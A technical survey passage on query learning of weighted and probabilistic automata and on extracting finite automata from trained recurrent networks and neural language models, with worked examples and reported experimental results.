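The learner needs a special start for the function that counts the a's. The value of ε is 0, so if ε were the only suffix, the row of ε would be zero, and a zero row cannot belong to a linearly independent set. In *On Optimal Learning Algorithms for Multiplicity Automata*, Bisht, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2006) have the learner first guess that every string has the value 0 ("multiplicity automata" is an older name for weighted automata). Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample a. With its suffixes ε and a in E, the row of ε is (0, 1). The row of a is (1, 2), which is not a multiple of (0, 1), so a joins S.

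| | prefix | ε | a | weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 0 | 1 | |
| S | a | 1 | 2 | |
| extension | b | 0 | 1 | row(ε) |
| extension | aa | 2 | 3 | 2·row(a) − row(ε) |
| extension | ab | 1 | 2 | row(a) |

L* would never terminate on this function, but here the table is closed. The weights give the matrix A_a = [[0, 1], [−1, 2]], which belongs to one of the correct two-state automata found earlier.

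The language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's takes more counterexamples to learn. Under the suffix ε, the rows of a and b are both 0, which is 0 times the row of ε, so the first table is closed with a single state. L* would already have added a second state.

| suffixes | prefixes in S | counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | aa |
| ε, a | ε, a | bb |
| ε, a, b | ε, a, b | abab |
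| ε, a, b, ab | ε, a, b, ab | none |

The learner's second guess is the same wrong automaton that the spectral recipe produced from the prefixes and suffixes ε and a. This time, though, the teacher returns the counterexample bb, and the learner adds the missing suffix.

Every counterexample leads to at least one new row in S. Suppose the table were still closed after step 3. The rows in S were already independent under the old suffixes, so the weights could not have changed, and the guess would be the same. But the table now contains the counterexample, and Balle and Mohri prove that the automaton reproduces every entry of a closed table, so the guess would be correct on its own counterexample, which is impossible. The number of independent rows cannot exceed the rank n of the Hankel matrix, so the learner makes at most n + 1 equivalence queries, including the initial guess of 0.

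### How many queries it takes

With an alphabet of k symbols and counterexamples of up to m symbols, this version needs on the order of k·m·n² membership queries. *Learning Functions Represented as Multiplicity Automata* (Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues, 2000) reduced this to the order of (k + log m)·n² by adding only one prefix and one suffix for each counterexample.

For example, the third guess above correctly predicts the row (0, 0, 0) for the prefix ab under the suffixes ε, a and b. It predicts the same row for aba, but the last entry should be 1 because abab is in the language. The learner adds ab, the last correct prefix, to S. It also adds ab to E, which is the next symbol, a, followed by the suffix that exposed the error, b. The new row must be independent of the old ones, because if it were a weighted sum of them, the guess would have used the same weights and predicted the entry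 correctly.

Binary search finds where the predictions go wrong, as in Rivest and Schapire's method for DFAs, but each step compares a row of up to n values instead of a single answer. For 50 states, ten symbols and counterexamples of 1,000 symbols, Bisht and colleagues' count comes to about 37,000 membership queries. The corresponding bound for DFAs was about 28,000.

Bisht and colleagues also prove that any learner that works for every field (a number system with all four arithmetic operations) needs at least (k − 1)·n² queries, or 22,500 in this example. The k matrices contain k·n² unknown numbers, the free choice of coordinates accounts for at most n² of them, and each query returns only one number.

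The algorithm can also learn functions that are not usually described as automata, such as decision trees. A decision tree checks variables one at a time until it reaches a leaf. If the variables' values are written as a string, a small automaton can check whether the string leads to a given leaf. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the sum of these automata, each multiplied by the value at its leaf, computes the same function as the tree. Beimel and colleagues obtained the best query bounds then known for decision trees, and showed how to learn polynomials over finite fields and bounded-degree polynomials over infinite ones. They also showed that some logical formulas joining many "and" conditions with "or" need more than polynomially many states, because several conditions can hold at once.

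### Why next-symbol probabilities make better entries

A *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton* (PDFA) is a DFA in which every state has a probability distribution over the next symbol. It emits a symbol from its current state's distribution, then moves to the next state for that symbol. If strings can end, an end mark counts as one more symbol. The two-state HMM from the earlier example is not a PDFA, because each additional *a* changes its distribution over the next symbol, and a PDFA can have no more such distributions than it has states.

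Consider a PDFA that tracks whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. After an even number, it emits a and b with probability 0.5 each. After an odd number, it emits a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8. Let f(u) be the probability that a sequence the PDFA generates begins with u.

| prefix u | f(u) | f(ua) | f(ub) | row divided by f(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
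| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1, 0.2, 0.8 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| aa | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| ab | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1, 0.2, 0.8 |

All five rows of string probabilities are different, although the machine has only two states. Each row contains the factor f(u), the probability of the prefix u, which does not affect what comes next. Dividing each row by f(u) leaves the next-symbol probabilities, which form only two different rows.

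String probabilities also shrink towards zero, because each symbol usually multiplies them by a factor below 1. At 0.5 per symbol, a string of 1,075 symbols has a probability that the usual 64-bit number format rounds to 0. Differences between states shrink too. Suppose two states behave identically for 40 symbols, each with probability 0.5, and then emit the symbol a with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The probabilities of the whole 41-symbol continuation differ by less than one trillionth, but the next-symbol probabilities after the first 40 symbols differ by 0.8.

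A PDFA is a weighted automaton, so the algorithm based on independent rows can learn its string probabilities. However, the learned automaton may have negative weights, and its coordinates need not correspond to the states of the PDFA. Recovering the states requires a method closer to L*.

### Tzeng's two kinds of access

*Learning Probabilistic Automata and Markov Chains via Queries* (Tzeng, 1992) gave such a method. Tzeng's "Markov chains" are PDFAs without an end mark. The learner can ask for the exact probability f(u) of any string u and make equivalence queries. If the symbols are 0 and 1, the ratio f(u0)/f(u) is the probability that 0 follows u. Tzeng runs L* with this ratio in place of the yes-or-no answer. The learner first groups prefixes with equal ratios, then separates two prefixes whenever appending some suffix gives them different ratios. The learner finds the correct machine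 in polynomial time.

As with DFAs, neither kind of query is enough alone. For string probabilities, Tzeng adapts the password argument to a PDFA that emits 0 and 1 with equal probability until it has emitted a secret string, and then changes its probabilities.

Tzeng's other model, the *probabilistic automaton*, reads a string instead of emitting one. Each symbol moves it to a random next state, and it accepts the string with some probability. Tzeng gives the learner a much stronger query here. The learner names a string, and the teacher returns the probability of each state after the machine has read it. The learner tries longer and longer strings and keeps those whose lists of probabilities are linearly independent, of which there are at most n. It then solves a system of linear equations and inequalities for the transition probabilities, without needing equivalence queries.

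This access reveals information about the automaton's internal states. In a DFA, the teacher would name the current state. Tzeng argues that this does not make the problem too easy, because deciding whether any probabilistic automaton fits a given list of such answers is still NP-complete. The learner therefore benefits from choosing its own strings. If equivalence queries are available, however, Bergadano and Varricchio's algorithm can learn the acceptance probabilities without seeing any states, provided the result may be a weighted automaton.

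Tzeng had also found a polynomial-time test of whether two probabilistic automata are equivalent, based on the same search for independent vectors. A teacher who has an automaton for the target can use this test to answer equivalence queries.

### Treating proportional rows as equal

_An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages_ (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from PDFAs to all deterministic weighted automata. These have one start state and at most one transition per symbol from each state, so a string follows a single path. The string's value is the product of the weights along that path, including an initial and a final weight. Two prefixes that lead to the same state have proportional rows, and the learner treats proportional rows as equal.

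To compare two rows, the learner divides each by the sum of its entries under the suffixes in E. The table also has a column for each symbol followed by each suffix in E. At the start, E contains only ε, so the sum is f(u) and the normalised rows are those in the last column of the table above. The weight of the transition from u on the symbol σ is the sum for uσ divided by the sum for u. In the example, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 from one state and 0.2 and 0.8 from the other, so the first guess is already the correct PDFA.

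The rest follows L*, including the closedness and consistency checks and the addition of all prefixes of a counterexample. Pasti and colleagues state a running time of order n⁵m²k². As printed, the algorithm can get stuck when the sum is zero. If only the string ab has a non-zero value, the sum for ε is 0, so the initial weight is 0 and the guess is 0 everywhere. The counterexample ab adds prefixes but no suffix, so the next guess is also 0 everywhere. Adding the suffixes of the counterexample as well would fix this case.

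Deterministic weighted automata can compute fewer functions than nondeterministic ones. The rows (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on of the a-counting function are not proportional, so no deterministic automaton can compute it by multiplying ordinary numbers, although a nondeterministic one can with two states. However, the method never subtracts weights, so it also works for some kinds of weights that Bergadano and Varricchio's algorithm cannot handle. One example is weights that add up along a path, where "multiplying" two weights means adding the numbers and "dividing" means subtracting them. With such weights, a single state can count the a's by assigning weight 1 to each.

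### Which weights allow learning

The algorithm based on independent rows works over any field, such as the rational numbers, the real numbers or a finite field. Integers are harder because division can produce fractions. *On Learning Polynomial Recursive Programs* (2023) notes that the algorithm may propose automata with fractional weights even if every value of the target is an integer.

*Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (van Heerdt, Kupke and colleagues, 2019) gave the first query-learning algorithm for automata with integer weights. Suppose the only suffix is ε and the rows of ε and a are 2 and 3. The second row is 1.5 times the first, which is enough over the rationals, but it is not an integer multiple, so over the integers the learner has to add a. Integer combinations of 2 and 3 then give every integer. This process terminates because each addition that does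 not raise the rank enlarges the set of integer combinations of the rows, which can happen only finitely often. *On Learning Polynomial Recursive Programs* gives a polynomial-time version. *Learning Weighted Automata over Number Rings, Concretely and Categorically* (2025) extends efficient learning to algebraic integers, which include numbers such as √2, and obtains automata of almost minimal size.

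Without subtraction, the method may never finish. *Feasibility of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (Daviaud and Johnson, 2023) discusses a function that gives 2ⁿ − 1 to a string of n a's. A two-state automaton using only the weights 0, 1 and 2 can compute it. Under the suffixes ε and a, the rows of a, aa and aaa are (1, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 15). The ratio of the second entry to the first is 3, then about 2.33, then about 2.14, and it keeps falling towards 2. A sum of earlier rows with non-negative weights cannot have a smaller ratio than all of them, so the learner has to add a new row for every longer run of a's. With subtraction, row(aa) is 3·row(a) − 2·row(ε).

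In a learner of this type, each state must be the row of some prefix. Daviaud and Johnson show that for some functions, no finite set of prefixes has rows that generate all the others, even though a finite automaton exists. One of its states then never occurs alone after any prefix, so the learner cannot observe it separately. Another obstacle is that for some kinds of weights, no algorithm can decide whether two automata are equivalent. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) instead uses a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions. If its algorithm terminates, it returns an automaton with the fewest possible states.

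### Why the answers must be exact

All these learners decide whether to add a state by testing whether numbers are exactly equal. If the teacher's values for the a-counting function contain small random errors, the two-state guess is slightly wrong on almost every string, so the teacher can always return a counterexample. Each counterexample adds a suffix for which the rows are no longer weighted sums of each other, so the learner adds another state. Balle and Mohri point out that random errors generally give a Hankel block the highest rank its size allows, however small the true rank is.

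PDFA learners have the same difficulty. Two prefixes with next-symbol probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5000001 belong to different states. Tzeng avoids rounding by assuming that all probabilities are fractions and that the learner can calculate with them exactly. Probabilities estimated from samples would differ even between two prefixes that lead to the same state.

Pasti and colleagues suggest using a language model as its own teacher, since it outputs probabilities. They also acknowledge that finite automata cannot efficiently represent every language model. If a model has infinitely many non-equivalent states, every finite automaton the learner proposes is wrong on some string, so the learner never finishes, even with exact answers.

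## Extracting finite automata from trained recurrent networks

An automaton is easier to extract from a network that only accepts or rejects strings than from a language model, because a yes-or-no answer contains no rounding error. Equivalence queries are still a problem, since nobody already has an automaton of the network to compare a guess with. The first extraction methods, from around 1990, grouped the network's hidden states into the states of a DFA, without using queries.

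### Dividing the hidden states into cells

The most widely used of these early methods comes from a 1992 paper by Giles and colleagues. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain it in detail and test it. Their networks have N hidden values between 0 and 1, one of which also serves as the output. The network accepts a string if the output is above 0.5 at the end of the string. In trained networks, the hidden states reached by different strings tend to form clusters, and Omlin and Giles conjecture that the clusters correspond to the states of a DFA the network has learned.

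To find the clusters, the method divides the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells. It then explores the cells, shortest strings first:

1. The cell containing the initial hidden state becomes the start state.
2. From there, the network reads each symbol in turn. The cell in which it ends up becomes the target of the transition for that symbol.
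3. If that cell is new, it becomes a new DFA state, and the exploration continues from the hidden state that first reached it. If the cell is already known, the exploration stops there.
4. When every state has a transition for every symbol, a standard algorithm merges equivalent states.

In one example, the network has two hidden values and accepts the strings over {0, 1} that do not contain 000. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the exploration reaches six of them. Merging equivalent states then gives the smallest DFA for the language, which has four states.

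The third step can introduce errors because every hidden state in a cell is assigned the transitions of the first one reached there. If the network treats two hidden states in the same cell differently, the DFA is wrong about one of them, and the procedure does not detect the mistake. A larger q makes such errors rarer but produces more cells.

Omlin and Giles therefore try q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first DFA that classifies all the training strings correctly. They tested this rule on a random language with a ten-state DFA, using networks with eight hidden values. After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of 1,000 symbols on average. The DFAs chosen by the rule misclassified 0.02%, while the other DFAs that fitted the training strings misclassified 4.41%. With 300 training strings, the networks misclassified 25.89% and the chosen DFAs 12.39%.

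The extracted DFAs were thus better than the networks they came from. Omlin and Giles explain in a companion paper, *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), that a network's performance deteriorates on long strings because its internal representation of the states is unstable. A DFA does not deteriorate in this way because its states are fixed.

Whether this is a success depends on the purpose. In *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson (2006) distinguishes *accuracy*, which measures how well the automaton matches the language the network was supposed to learn, from *fidelity*, which measures how well it matches the network itself. Someone who wants to find a network's mistakes needs fidelity. Jacobsson compares an extraction method that leaves those mistakes out of the automaton to a medical instrument that describes a sick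 patient as completely healthy.

The number of cells limits the method to small networks. With q = 2, eight hidden values give 256 cells, but 50 give 2⁵⁰, more than a quadrillion. The exploration visits only the cells that some string reaches, but there can still be too many. Weiss and colleagues tried the method with q = 2 on GRU networks, a common modern kind of RNN, with 50 to 500 hidden values per layer and target languages that had ten-state DFAs. After 1,000 seconds, the method had not finished a single DFA, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states. These partial DFAs lacked transitions needed to process almost all strings of 1,000 symbols. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but perhaps only because almost every hidden state had its own cell.

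Other researchers replaced the fixed grid with *k-means clustering*, which chooses k centres and assigns each hidden state to the nearest one. This gives k cells however many hidden values there are, but somebody has to choose k in advance. If k is too small, the clusters combine hidden states with different futures, and again the method cannot detect this.

### Kolen's objection

A finer grid does not always help. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) argued that the DFA states found this way can be products of the observer's partition. One of its two arguments concerns systems in which small differences grow exponentially. An example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Two numbers that differ by a millionth are about half a unit apart after 19 steps. Two numbers that start in the same cell will usually end up far apart, however small the cells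 are.

Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen built one with three hidden values and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At first all the points gave the same output. By the seventh step some outputs differed, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the whole region the network moves through. To an observer who sees only the cells, the same state and input seem to have several possible next states.

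The other argument uses a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the point is on the right or the left and writes down r or l. The result is a run of r's followed by a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. The language formed by these pairs of runs for all speeds is not regular, because recognising it requires counting the r's. It is *context-free*, which means that a finite automaton with an added stack can recognise it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a language that is not context-free and belongs to a richer class, the context-sensitive languages.

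Jacobsson suggests that this example may be flawed because the observer divides up time as well as space, whereas an RNN already moves in discrete steps. But the basic difficulty remains, since different partitions of a continuous space can give different machines. Kolen also limits the objection to people who want to understand the network. For someone who only wants a DFA and intends to throw the network away, its internal dynamics may not matter.

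Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that if a network computes a regular language, its hidden states must be organised like the states of the smallest DFA for that language. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that the theorem concerns networks that compute robustly. In such a network, each DFA state has its own region of hidden states, and these regions do not overlap, so a sufficiently fine grid will find the DFA. The theorem does not establish how fine the grid must be, or whether a given network computes robustly.

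Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised an experimental test of whether a trained network computes a regular language. They rounded the hidden states to a grid, found all the grid points the network can reach, and merged points that lead to the same outputs on all later inputs. As the grid becomes finer, the number of states left after merging should level off if the language is regular and keep growing if it is not.

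Blair and Pollack trained small networks with two hidden values on the *Tomita grammars*, seven languages over {0, 1} that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. These became the standard benchmark in this field. The fifth is this report's example language, with 0 and 1 in place of a and b. The table gives the size of the smallest DFA for each language and the number of states Blair and Pollack found once the network had learned its training strings.

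| | Language | Smallest DFA | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 5 | 264 | 806 |

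Five of the seven networks classified all their training strings correctly but had apparently learned languages that are not regular. With more training, networks 4 and 6 changed to regular languages, whose automata have four and three states respectively. Networks 2, 3 and 7 had not done so after 10,000 passes through the data.

Between passes 371 and 372, the weights of network 4 moved by only 0.004, but the number of states fell from 2,564 to 4. The finer grid revealed seven states in network 5, although its points were scattered with no visible clusters. So a network can recognize a regular language without forming visible clusters, and correct answers on the training strings do not guarantee that the language it recognizes is regular.

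Jacobsson accepts Kolen's criticism but concludes that researchers should ask how closely an extracted automaton approximates the network, rather than whether the network "is" an automaton. Das and Mozer changed the training by clustering the hidden states while the network was still learning, so that it would develop discrete states. Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx, changes the partition of the hidden states instead of the network. It starts with a coarse model and refines it step by step, using the network behavior that the current model doesn't capture.

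### The network as teacher

Weiss and colleagues also begin with a coarse partition, but L* builds the DFA and the partition only helps to find counterexamples. The method answers a membership query by running the network on the string. To answer an equivalence query, it explores the hidden states cell by cell, as Omlin and Giles did, and follows the same strings through the DFA that L* has proposed. Each cell should correspond to a single state of that DFA.

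A conflict arises when two strings u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the guess. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so some suffix s separates these two states, and the guess gives different answers for us and vs. The method then asks the network about both strings:

- If the network disagrees with the guess on one of them, that string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
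- If the network agrees with the guess on both, it treats u and v differently itself. Their hidden states should not share a cell, so the method splits the cell.

The method also compares the answers of the network and the guess on the strings it explores, and any disagreement is a counterexample.

The small hand-built network for the example language shows both outcomes. Its hidden state is always one of four vectors, and the guess is the earlier three-state automaton, which wrongly treats b and ab as equivalent. If all four vectors share one cell at the start, the strings ε and a conflict immediately, because the guess accepts ε and rejects a. The network agrees with the guess on both strings, so the method splits the cell. If a few more splits give each vector its own cell, the string abb then leads to the same cell as a, but it returns the guess to its start state. The network rejects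 abb and the guess accepts it, so abb is a counterexample.

The result would be different if b and ab still shared a cell. The exploration would continue only from b, which arrived first, and would never try abb. The cells and the guess would match perfectly, and the method would accept the wrong automaton. Agreement between the two therefore does not prove that either is correct. (In general, no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network and a DFA are equivalent.)

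To split a cell, Weiss and colleagues use a *support vector machine*, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The classifier separates the new hidden state from those that reached the cell earlier, and each split adds only one cell, however many hidden values the network has. The first split instead halves the space along each of the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, producing up to 1,024 cells. Without this finer split, the method might accept a very small wrong DFA too easily. For the same reason, the user supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the method checks every guess against them.

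This procedure answers part of Kolen's objection. A poor partition can slow it down or stop it too early, but cannot add states to the DFA. L* creates a new state only when adding the same suffix to two prefixes gives one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, every DFA that accepts exactly the same strings as the network needs at least as many states as the extracted DFA.

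Membership queries require only the network's outputs, but the search for counterexamples requires access to its hidden states, so someone who can only send strings to the network and see the results cannot use this method.

### What the extracted automata showed

Weiss and colleagues first trained one two-layer GRU network on each Tomita grammar, with a hidden size of 100 per layer. The method recovered each of the seven languages in under two seconds.

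They then generated 54 random languages with DFAs of five or ten states, trained a GRU or an LSTM network (another common kind of RNN) on each, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 of the 54 runs, the method finished with a DFA for exactly the target language. In one run it stopped too early, with two states for a five-state language. In others it ran out of time while the DFA was still growing. For three LSTM networks trained on five-state languages with five symbols, the last DFAs had 68, 59 and 115 states. These DFAs agreed with their networks on more than 99.7% of the random strings tested. The networks had therefore apparently learned the languages well but made rare mistakes, and the DFAs needed many extra states to reproduce them.

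Weiss and colleagues also used the language of strings with balanced parentheses, which no DFA can recognise. The alphabet consists of the two parentheses and 26 letters, and the letters may appear anywhere. A DFA can handle parentheses nested up to n deep with n + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to n and one for strings that can no longer be balanced. The training strings had up to 11 levels of nesting.

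For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran L* with random tests, trying up to 1,000 strings of each length. Both versions had 400 seconds. The table shows how often the final DFA agreed with the network on the training strings, and the greatest depth to which any guess was correct.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
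| GRU | random tests | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random tests | 94.19% | 3 |

Each new counterexample usually let L* learn one more level of nesting. The method used the hidden states to find short counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), most within ten seconds. A random string of six symbols has only a one in 482 million chance of being ((())). Random testing can find longer strings with letters between the parentheses, but for the LSTM network the third counterexample took 231 seconds.

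The search through the GRU network's hidden states also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The network had correctly classified all 44,000-plus of its training strings, and the random tests did not find the error. K-means clustering with up to 100 clusters did worse than both versions of L*. Its best DFAs only roughly matched the language to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

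Another LSTM network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepts 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @ sign. Random tests found nothing in 400 seconds beyond the example supplied at the start. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

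The 134-state DFA is useless as a description of the network, but it shows that the network treats at least 134 classes of prefixes differently, and so has learned something much more complicated than the rule for email addresses. The perfect test score could not reveal this, because the test strings came from the same generator as the training strings. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test results.

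In another case, the network had not learned the intended language, whose strings contain the digits 1 to 5 in order with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds. The method continued to search and 85 seconds later found that the network accepts aca11, whose only digit is 1. After 400 seconds, the DFA had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings. An extraction method designed for accuracy would have stopped at the correct automaton and missed the network's error.

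Weiss and colleagues conclude that people should interpret good test results "with extreme caution". Their results also show a limit of L*, which assumes that the network follows a simple rule exactly. Even rare exceptions can therefore make the DFA very large and the extraction slow.

### Query access alone

*A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahed and Omlin, 2004) had already avoided the clustering step. Jacobsson's survey lists their approach as the only one up to then that ignored the hidden states during extraction.

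Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box and learn a DFA from it with a PAC guarantee. They use the network to answer membership queries and replace equivalence queries with random tests. The resulting DFA therefore probably disagrees with the network on only a small fraction of strings from the test distribution. The procedure works for any classifier of strings. Its guarantee concerns fidelity to the network, so if the network has learned the wrong language, the DFA should reproduce that language.

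This guarantee can mean little if the distribution is unsuitable, as the balanced parentheses example shows. Almost no random string over the 28 symbols contains deeply nested, balanced parentheses. A DFA that is correct only to depth 2 will therefore almost certainly satisfy the guarantee for uniformly random strings, although one such DFA disagreed with the GRU network on about 13% of the network's training strings. Tests drawn from the training distribution would expose these errors quickly, but they might still miss strings like 25.net. The method of Weiss and colleagues is better at finding such strings but gives no bound on the remaining error.

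Checking one property of a network may not require a DFA for its whole language. Mayr, Visca and Yovine, in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn only the strings that the network accepts but that violate the property. For the email network, the property might be that every accepted string contains an @ sign. The answer to a membership query is then yes if the network accepts the string and the string contains no @.

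Learning the language of a network's property violations can be much easier than learning the network's whole language. If the network never violates the property, the language of violations is empty, and a one-state DFA is enough, however complex the network's other behaviour is. If the learner finds violations, the DFA describes them. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca use the DFA in this way to give a readable account of the errors. If the learned language is empty, violations are probably rare under the test distribution, but they may still exist.

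### Learning from recorded runs

L* needs a finite alphabet, since it tries every symbol in every state. Many recurrent networks read real numbers, such as sensor measurements. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method for extracting automata from such networks without queries, using recorded runs that contain the network's inputs, hidden states and outputs.

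The transitions of a *lattice automaton* carry sets of inputs instead of single symbols. Slimi and colleagues use intervals as these sets, or boxes if each input consists of several numbers. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm then combines the recorded runs into a tree, with at most one branch per class at each node. If four runs begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they share a first branch, which carries the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Each node also records the smallest box around the network's hidden states at that point.

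Next, the algorithm merges nodes whose boxes have centres in similar directions from the origin, following a 2022 method by Merrill and Tsilivis for finite alphabets. A parameter sets how similar the directions must be, and the similarity score prevents accepting nodes from merging with rejecting ones. Merging turns the tree into an automaton with loops. This automaton accepts every recorded string that the network accepts. It may also accept strings that the network rejects, and if there are too few runs, it may reject strings that the network accepts.

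Slimi and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Tomita grammars and on a new version in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. In both cases the automata agreed with the networks on all test strings. They had one to four states and took a few seconds to extract. (These corrected results replace those of an earlier workshop version, which contained errors in the program and in the training of the networks.)

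The new benchmark is not much harder than the old one, however, because the classes of inputs that matter are the two ranges of numbers in the definition. If the chosen classes are too coarse, the algorithm can treat two runs as identical even though the network gives different answers for them. The algorithm can detect such contradictions, and the user can then try finer classes, but the algorithm does not find suitable classes itself. Finding them may be the hardest part of extracting an automaton from a network that reads real measurements.

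Someone who wants the target language may not need a recurrent network. *DeepDFA* (2024) learns an automaton directly from labelled strings by training a probabilistic version of a DFA like a neural network. On the Tomita grammars and random DFAs, it was more accurate than extraction from a trained RNN and found automata closer to the target's size. It also outperformed an exact method based on a SAT solver when the target had more than 20 states or some labels were wrong. However, an automaton learned directly from the data contains no information about a particular network's mistakes.

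### Automata that form during training

Extraction can also show how a network learns a regular language. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained RNNs to report whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which a two-state DFA can do. One of their networks had 100 hidden values and saw all strings of up to ten symbols during training. Such networks sometimes go on to give correct answers for strings of 10,000 symbols, although the training never rewards this.

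To follow the process, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They treated each hidden state as a separate automaton state instead of dividing the space into cells, so two strings share an automaton state only if they lead to the same hidden state.

At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs, because the initial weights were small. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string (a full tree for strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 nodes), so the network had in effect memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton had become finite, the error on longer strings dropped suddenly, at all lengths at once.

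Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by the continuity of the network. Suppose that two strings have nearby hidden states and need the same answers after every continuation. If the network's answers for one are already correct, moving the other hidden state closer will usually improve its answers too. Training can therefore reduce the error by bringing the two together. In a simplified mathematical model, they merge completely only if

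C < N · G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G measures how much the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. If the initial weights are small, G is below 1 and longer strings merge more easily. With G = 0.5, for example, adding one symbol to the shorter string doubles the right-hand side.

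The model also requires that the two strings have the same correct answer after any given continuation. This is Myhill-Nerode equivalence, restricted to the continuations in the training data. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and every pair met this requirement. Many other equivalent pairs did not merge, especially pairs from short strings. The final automaton therefore had more states than necessary, but the standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced it to the two-state DFA.

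The outcome depended on the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, as the formula predicts. With too little data or weights that were too large, the network kept its tree. It still classified every training string correctly, but on strings of 100 symbols it did no better than chance. The boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for languages from randomly generated automata and for a different activation function.

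They also looked for mergers in a transformer that learned to subtract numbers modulo a fixed number. Its hidden states showed no clear pattern of merging, but its attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position influences the others, did. An RNN passes its hidden state from one symbol to the next, so a merger can create a transition back to an earlier state, forming a loop that handles strings of any length. A transformer does not pass a hidden state along in this way, and it is less clear how mergers could give it a finite automaton.

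## Extracting weighted and probabilistic automata from neural language models

A neural language model rarely predicts exactly the same probabilities after two different prefixes, so an extraction method needs a rule for which differences to ignore. Spectral methods discard small singular values, while methods based on L* treat similar next-symbol probabilities as equal.

### Filling a Hankel block from the network

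Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, used the spectral method to extract a weighted automaton from a network. They assumed that the user can send strings to the network but cannot see its hidden states or training data. They multiplied the network's next-symbol predictions to get the probability of each string, filled the Hankel blocks with these probabilities, and computed the automaton from the blocks.

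Ayache and colleagues chose the prefixes and suffixes by drawing random strings in which every symbol was equally likely. They added all the prefixes of each string to one set and all its suffixes to another until both sets were large enough. They acknowledge that strings generated by the network itself might have been better, but uniform sampling also works for black boxes that cannot generate strings. The main experiments used blocks with 300, 400 or 800 prefixes and as many suffixes, and some further runs went up to 1,400. They kept between 1 and 100 singular values, which gave automata with the same number of states.

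They trained networks with two GRU layers on the 48 synthetic problems of the PAutomaC competition, whose targets have 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. They also used two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of sensor readings of fuel consumption in trucks.

The first measure was *perplexity*, which is low if the automaton gives high probabilities to the strings that are likely under the reference model. On all but two of the synthetic problems, the automaton's perplexity was close to the network's. Automata with about 25 states were often nearly as good as those with 100, and for one problem a five-state automaton came within 0.2% of the network's perplexity. On the truck data, the automata reached a perplexity of about 1.35, where the best possible value was 1.25.

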